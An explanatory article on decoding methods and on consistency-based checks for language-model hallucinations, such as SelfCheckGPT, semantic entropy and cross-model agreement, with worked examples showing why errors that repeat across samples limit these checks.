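# Using consistency checks to keep a language model factual while it writes

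## How a model writes and how finished text is checked

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its sentences read smoothly whether or not they are true, so a reader who does not already know a date usually cannot tell whether the model invented it. Researchers have built several kinds of test to find invented statements. Many of them check consistency by comparing a statement with what the same model writes on another attempt, with what a different model writes, or with a trusted document. These checks normally mark the doubtful parts of a finished text. Using them to steer a model while it is still writing is harder, partly because of how these models write.

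### Choosing the next token

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and the prefix (the part of the answer that exists so far) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, decoding, turns the probabilities into text. It picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix. The probability of a whole answer *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over the steps:

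$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A model writing a short biography of a little-known chemist might reach the words "She was born in". If each year is a single token, the model might give 1912 a probability of 0.6, and 1915 and 1921 0.2 each.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model writes 1912 every time. The resulting sentence is the same as if the model had given 1912 a probability of 0.99, so the text doesn't show the doubt that was in the probabilities.

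Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about six answers in ten will have 1912. One complete answer drawn in this way is a sample. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is. The model computes a raw score *z* for each token, and the probability of token *v* is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

At *T* = 1 the chemist's years keep their probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At *T* = 0.5 they become roughly 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and at *T* = 2 roughly 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. As *T* falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The underlying scores stay the same. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature alters only how aggressively decoding explores them. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-p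 sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold such as 0.9.

Greedy decoding can miss the answer that is most probable overall. If token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and a continuation at 0.9, greedy decoding picks A, even though the pair starting with B is more probable (0.36 against 0.18). Beam search addresses this by keeping several partial answers, extending each of them, and retaining those with the highest total log-probability. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it suits translation and summarisation, where there is more or less one right output. It does badly in open-ended writing, where Holtzman and colleagues showed it falling into repetitive loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). *The Probabilistic Structure of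 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that builders of conversational systems had largely given it up by then.

None of these procedures uses information from outside the model. Beam search is the most thorough at finding probable text, but the text it finds can still be false.

### False, or merely unsupported

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that reads as fact but is false or unsupported. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it in nearly the same words. The definition contains two standards. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source, even if that source is wrong.

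A news article used as an illustration in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows how text can be faithful without being factual, and vice versa. The article, about the choice of a candidate for the 2016 London mayoral election, mentions "current mayor Boris Johnson". If a model were given the article in 2020 and asked who the mayor of London is, the answer "Boris Johnson" would be faithful but no longer factual, since Johnson had left that office four years earlier, while "Sadiq Khan" would be factual but unfaithful. One of the summarisation systems in the experiment called Khan a "former London mayor", which was untrue and not supported by the article.

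Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something that the article did not support. Most of the unsupported material was added from outside the article, and over 90% of those additions were wrong. The systems are long obsolete, so these rates are out of date, but the correct additions still matter for how faithfulness is defined. For example, one system added the year 2016, which was correct but not in the article, so a strict test of faithfulness would reject it.

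Definitions of hallucination differ. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the word only for output that conflicts with the prompt or the model's training data. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. This answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it is consistent with the prompt and the training data, so they count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. A wider definition would count it as both. The narrower definition is useful because the two faults need different remedies. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but it needs newer information to give the correct answer, Paris.

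Consistency checks measure different things depending on what they compare the text with. Comparing it with a supplied document measures faithfulness to that document. Comparing it with an encyclopaedia comes close to measuring factuality, to the extent that the encyclopaedia is correct and complete. Comparing it with other samples from the same model measures self-consistency, which is neither faithfulness nor factuality, though researchers use it as a sign of truth. This last check needs no source, but it misses any error on which all the samples agree.

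### Scoring a claim against further samples

A paragraph often contains too much to be judged true or false as a whole, and so does many a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that sentences from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split texts into short statements with one piece of information each, which they called atomic facts. "Atomic claims" is a better name, since many of them are false. For example, "She was born in Uppsala in 1912 and trained as a chemist" contains three atomic claims, one each about her birthplace, birth year and profession. A language model usually does the splitting.

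The check then draws *k* further samples, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, for the same prompt and scores each claim *c* by the average probability that a sample supports it:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(r_j \text{ supports } c)$$

*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula in this form and averages it over all the claims to score a whole answer.

The probability inside the sum often comes from an entailment model, a classifier that reads two pieces of text and estimates whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Suppose five more biographies of the chemist give her birth year as 1912, 1912, 1912, 1915 and 1921, and the entailment model puts their support for "She was born in 1912" at 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. The claim's score is the average, 0.59. A sample that never mentions her birth neither supports nor contradicts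 the claim, but under the plain formula it lowers the score just as a different year would.

The best-known early version of the idea is *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), by Manakul and colleagues. They had GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, write 238 passages about people with Wikipedia biographies, and annotators labeled each of the 1,908 sentences for accuracy. For every passage they drew 20 more samples and measured how well each sentence agreed with them. The method needs neither a database nor access to the model's probabilities, so it works on a system that returns only text. Unlike the formula above, it scores whole sentences instead of atomic claims, and its scale is reversed, so 1 means a likely hallucination. The variant that uses an entailment model also leaves silence out of the score and weighs only contradiction against support.

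Manakul and colleagues reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how precise a detector remains as it selects more sentences. The entailment variant scored 92.5 out of 100 at picking out inaccurate sentences. Random flagging would have scored 73, because about 73% of GPT-3's sentences contained some error. A better comparison is the average of GPT-3's own token probabilities, which scored 83. Picking out accurate sentences was harder, and the same variant scored 66 against a chance level of 27. So in 2023, agreement between samples was a useful indicator of truth, and a better one than token probabilities, for a model that was wrong most of the time about the people in question.

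Later results have been weaker in some settings. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small open models. It scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random error above a random correct item (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Self-consistency over five samples reached 0.638. Having the model evaluate its own answer did slightly better, at 0.688, and three of the six detectors tended to give correct answers worse scores than errors. The models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so these results are mainly a reason to retest a detector before using it on a different model.

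### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is related to the support score, but it is calculated for a question rather than a claim. It measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it because token probabilities can be split between different wordings of the same answer. For example, a model may divide probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when it consistently gives Paris as the capital of France.

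The computation has three steps. It draws several answers to the question, groups those that mean the same, and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. Writing *p*ᵢ for the share of group *i*,

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the chemist, three of the five samples have 1912, one has 1915 and one has 1921. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 \approx 0.95$$

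in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Five identical years would give 0, and five different ones ln 5, or about 1.61. The figure of 0.95 says nothing about which year is right. It applies to the question of her birth, and so it casts the same doubt on an answer of 1912 as on one of 1921, whereas the support score would separate them.

This is the discrete version, which only counts answers. If the model's probabilities are available, the shares can be calculated from them instead. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when these are treated as three separate answers, but falls to 0.33 when the two forms of Paris are grouped together with a combined probability of 0.9.

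The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs by hand, and their entailment model matched their labels in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error. Asked when a television service launched, the model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method split the answers into two groups and indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any.

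Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of question set and model, using ten samples per question and models from 2023. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled examples to read the model's internal state. They intend the measure to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they exclude errors that the model has learned and repeats consistently.

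Longer text needed an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues took finished biographies by GPT-4, extracted 150 claims about 21 people, and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled answers to those questions and computed the entropy. This method needs a claim to exist before it can be checked, which matters for any attempt to check text while a model is writing it. Regenerating the next sentence several times from the same prefix and comparing the versions would not measure doubt about the facts, because a biography has no fixed order and one version may go on to the person's family while another goes on to their profession.

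### The tests, and what they count

Five tests recur in research on keeping models factual.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer 817 questions that invite a common misconception | Answers that assert nothing false, often combined with how informative they are |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Answers that match a reference |
| NQ-Open | Answer real Google Search queries without a source text | Answers that match a reference |
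| FActScore | Write a biography | Share of atomic claims that Wikipedia supports |
| LongFact | Describe a subject at length, often in over a thousand tokens | Precision and recall of atomic claims |

A recent gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence on its own. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the test, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully and a human participant answered 94% truthfully. By 2025, Bang and colleagues considered the test saturated because its questions had ended up in training data. They also found mistakes among its reference answers.

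The two tests of long text count claims. Claim precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, or that the chosen source supports. Claim recall is the share of the claims an answer should make that it does make. Nobody can list everything worth saying about a subject, so LongFact's usual measure sets a nominal target for the number of true claims. Cheng and colleagues describe recall@128 as the number of true claims divided by 128, and F1@128 as a combination of that figure and precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are.

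An answer with 40 claims, of which 36 are true, has a precision of 0.90, a recall@128 of 0.28 and an F1 of 0.43. A longer answer with 96 true claims out of 120 has a lower precision, 0.80, but a much higher F1, 0.77. It also contains 24 false claims, compared with four in the shorter answer, so whether it is better depends on the reader.

A model can easily raise its precision by saying less. Min and colleagues point this out about their own FActScore, which measures only precision and excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that reply would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness as well. Papers that report higher precision from a method should also report how many true claims remain.

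The first FActScore results, from 2023, were low. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Precision also dropped towards the end of each answer. Min and colleagues suggested that this was because models put the best-documented facts first and because early errors lead to later ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of this kind in controlled experiments. It confirmed that longer answers are less precise and traced most of the decline to the model running out of facts that it can recall reliably, with the spread of earlier errors playing a smaller part. If that holds generally, stopping at the right point will help more than catching each error early.

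All these scores apply to existing text. Once a model has written "She was born in 1912", a checker can sample five more biographies of the chemist and count how often each birth year appears. During decoding, the model has to choose the year with only "She was born in" to go on, and drawing more samples at that point delays the answer. Can a score used to check text also guide the model's choice of words as it writes?

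## What agreement between samples shows about truth

A consistency score is worth following during writing only if agreement is a good sign of truth. Every method that samples a model repeatedly and trusts the claims that recur relies on the same argument:

1. A model that knows a fact repeats it across samples.
2. A model that does not know the fact invents details, and these vary from sample to sample.
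3. So a claim that recurs across samples is more likely to be true.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first two steps are plausible. If a model trained to predict text has learned the answer to a question, it should put most of its probability on that answer. Otherwise, it should spread the probability over plausible answers. Samples of the chemist's birth year would agree in the first case and vary in the second. The argument often holds, as the SelfCheckGPT results showed. But both steps have exceptions, and the exceptions to the second set a limit on accuracy that taking more samples cannot raise.

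### True answers that vary

Correct answers sometimes differ only in wording, and grouping answers by meaning removes most of that variation. But samples can also contradict a correct answer. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college. It answered correctly at temperature zero, but several samples at a higher temperature contradicted that answer, so a consistency check would have flagged it.

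Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how stable correct answers are when the prompt changes slightly. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions and, on most tests, shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt. Llama 2 13B Chat, from 2023, scored about 35% on a medical test called Med-HALT in every arrangement, but its answers to about 60% of the individual questions changed with the order of the options. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, models typically answered 25–30% of the questions correctly but gave consistently correct answers to only 15–20%. A system that accepts only repeated answers will lose the unstable correct ones, although many of those were presumably lucky guesses and step 1 covers only facts that the model has learned.

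### Errors that repeat

Failures of the second step are more serious, because they let false claims through. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, whether 3691 is prime, which it is. The model answered no in all three samples, twice giving 7 and 13 as divisors and once 7 and 19. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from trivia. When asked what sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" three times. When asked who composed *The Mission*, it gave three different wrong answers, as the second step predicts.

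The model probably repeated the baseball answer because it was likelier than any other single guess. If so, obscure subjects don't guarantee varied answers. Repeated errors are usually attributed to common misconceptions the model has learned, of the kind that TruthfulQA tests, but that is unlikely here, since few people can have written that Noto plays baseball. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn" and describes them as having the same low entropy and high confidence as well-learned facts, which makes the two hard to tell apart statistically.

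### Why more samples do not remove the problem

Samples from one model are independent only in the sense that one draw does not affect the next. They all come from the same probabilities, which the model learned from the same data, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation of a claim. Twenty samples give a better estimate than five of what the model tends to write, but they add no new information about the world.

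Suppose that 70% of a model's claims are true, and that a true claim recurs in any further sample with probability 0.9. A fifth of the false claims are repeated errors, which are just as likely to recur, and the rest recur with probability 0.05. Out of 1,000 claims, 700 are then true, 60 are repeated errors and 240 are errors that vary. One further sample repeats about 630 of the true claims, 54 of the repeated errors and 12 of the varying errors. Of these 696 recurring claims, 90.5% are true, compared with 70% of the original 1,000.

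If a claim must recur in all of *k* further samples, the share of surviving claims that are true is

$$P(\text{true} \mid k \text{ recurrences}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9^k}{0.7 \times 0.9^k + 0.06 \times 0.9^k + 0.24 \times 0.05^k}$$

The last term soon becomes negligible, and the factor 0.9ᵏ then cancels out. What remains is 0.7/0.76, or 92.1%.

| Further samples that must all repeat the claim | Surviving claims that are true | True claims that survive | Surviving claims that would be true if every false claim recurred with probability 0.22 |
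|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 81% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 73% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 35% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows why it is a mistake to treat samples as independent. False claims in the example recur with probability 0.22 on average, and someone who knew only that average would expect a claim to be almost certain if three samples agreed with it. But the second sample adds only 1.5 percentage points to the probability that the claim is true, and the third adds hardly anything, while each sample discards a tenth of the remaining true claims. A looser rule, such as keeping whatever recurs in most of 20 samples, would keep nearly all the true claims but also nearly all the repeated errors, so the ceiling would still be 92.1%.

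The ceiling depends on what share of the false claims are repeated errors. If that share were two thirds instead of a fifth, the ceiling would fall to 0.7/0.9, or 77.8%, not far above the 70% the model achieves with no check.

### How often errors repeat

Darshan and colleagues took three samples per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. Among the questions where no sample contained the right answer, they counted how often at least two samples gave the same wrong one. This happened on 62–67% of those questions for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the question set, and on 59–77% for Qwen2.5 7B. The share was only 16–30% for Dream, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

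These shares probably overstate the problem. A wrong answer with a probability of one half has an even chance of appearing at least twice in three samples, and the count leaves out questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. The shares also depend on the model. Dream and LLaDA, another model that fills in masked words, both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17.

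Disagreement between samples distinguished errors that varied across samples from correct answers with an AUC of 0.80–0.96. For errors that repeated across samples, the AUC was 0.34–0.55, about what guessing would give. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures disagreement. They repeated the test with two measures they had not used for sorting, one based on shared words and one on similarity of meaning across whole responses. The AUC gap between the two kinds of error narrowed from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained for every model and question set.

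Some of the repetition comes from the later stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 of these errors, while each tuned version made between 560 and 2,061. Ten further samples per question reproduced the same false name for 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors. These errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, which fits the baseball example better than it fits popular misconceptions.

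The 68.4% covers only confident errors, which made up about 5–16% of the tuned models' wrong answers, so it is not a rate for errors in general. The same caution applies to the AUC for semantic entropy, which Huang and colleagues put at 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. Other tests on models of similar size have found agreement more informative. But when Huang and colleagues tried five remedies for confident errors at the time of answering, including sampling for self-consistency, none removed more than about 8% of them while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

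### Comparing the detectors

Better formulas for measuring agreement between samples will soon stop helping if the agreement itself contains limited information. Xue and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on correct labels to predict errors from the pairwise agreement among ten samples. They used its accuracy to estimate the best that any formula could do with the same agreement scores. On two question sets and three models, the best existing formula came close to that estimate. A more powerful network or more training data might have raised the estimate, but the result suggests that the choice between semantic entropy and its alternatives matters less than the information in the agreement scores they all use.

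*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared 15 detectors on three models, with 500 questions from each of four sets and five samples per question. Six detectors measured agreement. The table gives the AUC of the best of those six in each case, which slightly overstates the approach's performance because the best detector differs from case to case.

| Questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
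| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.653 | 0.655 |
| HaluEval, a test built around invented wrong answers | 0.656 | 0.579 | 0.571 |
| PopQA, on well-known and obscure subjects | 0.666 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| SelfAware, questions with no answer | 0.587 | 0.499 | 0.499 |

On TriviaQA, agreement between samples was a much better guide to truth for the small model than for the two larger ones. Chauhan attributes this to stronger models more often repeating their remaining errors confidently. PopQA shows the opposite pattern, so agreement is not always less useful for larger models. On the unanswerable questions, the models tended to invent the same answer every time. Every kind of detector did little better than guessing, including separate models acting as judges, which had no access to the answer either.

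Simple measures of agreement can do as well as elaborate ones. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), counting overlapping words reached an AUC of 0.836 on TriviaQA answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.723 for SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant and 0.691 for semantic entropy. However, the model answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly, so the differences could easily be due to chance. TriviaQA answers are also short, which makes word overlap a better guide than it would be in a biography.

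Another approach, which Farquhar and colleagues also used for biographies, is to question the model about each detail in its answer. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConFactCheck, which picks out names, numbers and other key terms, turns each into a question and compares the model's new answer with the original text. It also flags a detail if the model's probabilities for the new answer are nearly even. The paper reports the area under the precision–recall curve for two models on four datasets. ConFactCheck beat SelfCheckGPT's best variant in three of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in four, including both on biographies. Its main advantage is needing fewer calls to the model. It does not help when the model repeats an error, such as giving the same wrong date every time.

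### Changing the question or the model

To catch an error that the model repeats across samples, a check has to change something other than the random draw. In SAC3, Zhang and colleagues had the model write ten rephrasings of each question and discarded any that changed its meaning. They then compared question-answer pairs rather than answers alone, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. When they reworded the question about 3691 as "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the same model answered correctly, which exposed its earlier error.

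Rephrasing raised the AUC from 0.659 to 0.994 on a set of questions about prime numbers. This result is less impressive than it looks because every number in the set was prime, so a model that leaned towards "yes" on the rephrased questions would have produced much the same score. The gains on ordinary questions were smaller, from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and from 0.705 to 0.772 on NQ-Open.

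Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how many of a model's errors can be corrected by rephrasing the question. They asked two open models the same questions in many wordings, with several instructions and decoding settings. With ten wordings, 62% of the questions first answered wrongly got a correct answer at least once, and 36% never did. (They call the persistent errors "confabulations", the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage.) Even when rephrasing did produce a correct answer, it typically did so in only 13–17% of the rephrasings. Rephrasing can therefore reveal that an answer is doubtful, but a vote among the answers would often still choose a wrong one.

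The other option is to compare the answer with those of a second model, which may not make the same error. In SAC3, adding the open model Guanaco-33B to the rephrasings raised the AUC on HotpotQA from 0.813 to 0.870, but left it unchanged at 0.772 on NQ-Open. On the senator questions, the two second models SAC3 tested detected only 21% and 46% of the false answers when used without the first model, because they declined to answer many questions.

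Xue and colleagues found more consistent gains across 20 pairs of models. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose by about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. Even a weaker second model helped if its answers were not weighted too heavily. To save computation, they consulted the second model only when the first model's agreement with itself was neither high nor low. The saving was modest, because keeping 95% of the gain still meant sending 72–87% of the questions to the second model. This is to be expected if the first model repeats its errors, since the answers on which it agrees with itself most are then the ones where a second model can add new information.

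Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, checked answers sentence by sentence. They drew samples from several models with varied prompts, and another model judged whether each sample supported or contradicted each sentence. On 847 answers from the FELM benchmark, their system scored an F1 of 65.1 out of 100 at identifying answers that contained errors, against 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT. When one model produced all the samples, the score fell to 62.0. For individual sentences, using several models added only 0.7 points, whereas changing the judge and how it received the sentences raised F1 from 49.2 to 56.1. Some of the apparent gain from cross-model agreement may therefore depend on how well the judge compares texts, or on facts it learned in training. The same may be true when a larger model monitors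 a smaller one during writing.

A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. In the invented example, suppose the errors that vary between samples are already gone and a second model confirms 90% of the true claims. If it also repeats 20% of the remaining errors, the share of surviving claims that are true rises from 92.1% to 98.1%. If it repeats 60% of them, the share rises only to 94.6%.

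Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so shared training need not explain the whole difference. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the most accurate models may be the least useful for checking one another.

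Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors are not the only cause, because weaker models also lower the vote's accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar overlap in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

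Choosing the models carefully recovers part of the loss. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how poorly their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. This is a useful gain for a method that needs no labelled answers, but most of the errors remain.

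### Evidence, confidence and truth

Agreement between samples most directly measures the model's confidence, meaning how much probability it gives an answer under a particular prompt. This can help in deciding when the model should abstain. Agreement is evidence of truth only where the model's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones, and people have to establish that by comparing answers with the facts.

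Agreement cannot define truth. If developers use agreement both to select a system's answers and to measure its success, a repeated error counts as a perfect result. For example, Ganesh and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 3 8B which drug to give a pregnant woman with signs of Lyme disease. The base model's answer changed with the order of the options. The tuned version did better on consistency because it chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was among the options.

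Even as a measure of confidence, agreement depends on what the prompt allows. When Kim, Gal and colleagues added an instruction that let the models say "I don't know", the share of errors they classed as persistent fell from 36% to 4%, and most of the difference became expressions of uncertainty. Their rule was lenient, since they reclassified a question the model never answered correctly if it expressed uncertainty under even one wording. But the drop still suggests that many repeated answers were guesses, made because the prompt required an answer.

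Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common detectors pick up consistency and not correctness, but their figures are less clear-cut. They averaged each detector's scores for every model and tested whether the averages differed between right and wrong answers, and between stable and unstable ones. On TruthfulQA, a score modelled on SelfCheckGPT clearly separated stable answers from unstable ones (p < 0.001) but not right from wrong (p = 0.065). On a set of statements from Wikipedia, it clearly separated right from wrong (p = 0.001) but not stable from unstable (p = 0.058). The type of error may explain part of this difference, because most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed, while the Wikipedia set had a mixture of persistent and unstable ones. A threshold for agreement that works on one kind of question can therefore fail on another, so developers need to test it on the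 kind of text their system will write.

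## Why a check on finished text is not yet a rule for writing

Suppose a check separates true claims from false ones well on the kind of text a system produces. To use it during writing, developers have to turn it into a rule for choosing the next token or sentence. This is hard for several reasons, most of which apply even if the check is very good.

### A prefix is not yet a claim

A consistency check scores complete claims, but at most points during writing, the text so far ends partway through a claim. A checker that treated "Sydney is the capital" as a full statement would reject it, although the sentence may continue "of New South Wales".

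A rule for writing needs the expected score of the prefix instead. This is the average score of all the answers that could grow out of the prefix, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. If *z* is a possible remainder of the answer,

$$V(x, y_1, \ldots, y_t) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t) \; \text{score}(y_1, \ldots, y_t, z)$$

If the chemist's biography has reached "She was born in" and each year's support score equals the probability the model gives that year, the three completions score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The expected score of the prefix is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Adding "1912" raises it to 0.6, and adding "1915" lowers it to 0.2. A model that maximised the expected score would therefore write "1912", whether or not that is the right year.

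In a real answer the sum covers far too many texts to list, so a system has to estimate it. One way is to look ahead by sampling *m* completions, scoring them and taking the average. If each completion is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{m}}$$

If a prefix has a true value of 0.5, estimating that value from five completions gives a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to distinguish the prefix from one with a value of 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 completions.

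The alternative is to train a second model to predict the final score from the prefix. This is much faster, but the predictor also learns the check's mistakes. In addition, it is trained on answers that the language model wrote without the rule. Once the rule changes which tokens the language model picks, the completions will differ, and the average scores the predictor learned may no longer apply.

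Some methods use a substitute instead of estimating the expected score. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) compares the probabilities that a larger reference model and the writing model give each new token. It gives early tokens more weight because more of the answer depends on them. This works on unfinished text, but it measures whether the larger model would have chosen similar words, and two models can word the same facts differently.

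In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) train a probe that scores candidate tokens before the model picks one. The probe predicts how much a token's log-probability would fall if the researchers switched off a group of middle layers that contribute strongly to factual answers. Hallucinated tokens were more likely to show unusually large falls, so the method penalises tokens for which the probe predicts such a fall. With this method, the FActScore of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.1 to 67.2, but those of two other models rose by less than a point. On questions from Google Search, Llama's exact matches fell from 10.1% to 1.8%.

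### Early words shape later ones

Ordinary decoding never goes back to change a token, so an early error can shape the rest of the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this problem of commitment with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. Another asked whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college, and the answer was always no. Each question in the third set listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether there was a route between two cities that the flights did not connect.

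ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and both always went on to justify the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its supporting claim alone, in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They call the rejected claims snowballed hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model makes to support an earlier error but rejects when asked about them separately. Every claim in this part of the test was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised the scores. ChatGPT did not show this tendency uniformly, since it rejected only 37% of its false factorisations.

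Raising the temperature barely changed the error rates. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the rates to 9% and 4%, which fits the explanation, because the models then reasoned before answering. Current reasoning models do this by default, but they can commit to a guess while reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, tentatively guessed the year of an honour, invented supporting details and became increasingly confident.

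In a more recent experiment, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026, *From Architecture to Output*) collected 111 answers from three models, each containing a wrong fact that led to further claims. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing the error with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when asked the question afresh, the models answered correctly for only 2 of the 111 items. So on these obscure questions, the early error was not keeping the models from using facts they knew. Part of the improvement may also come from selecting only answers in which further claims built on the error. The researchers did not test whether later errors would also fall if the model simply wrote a new continuation after its original mistake.

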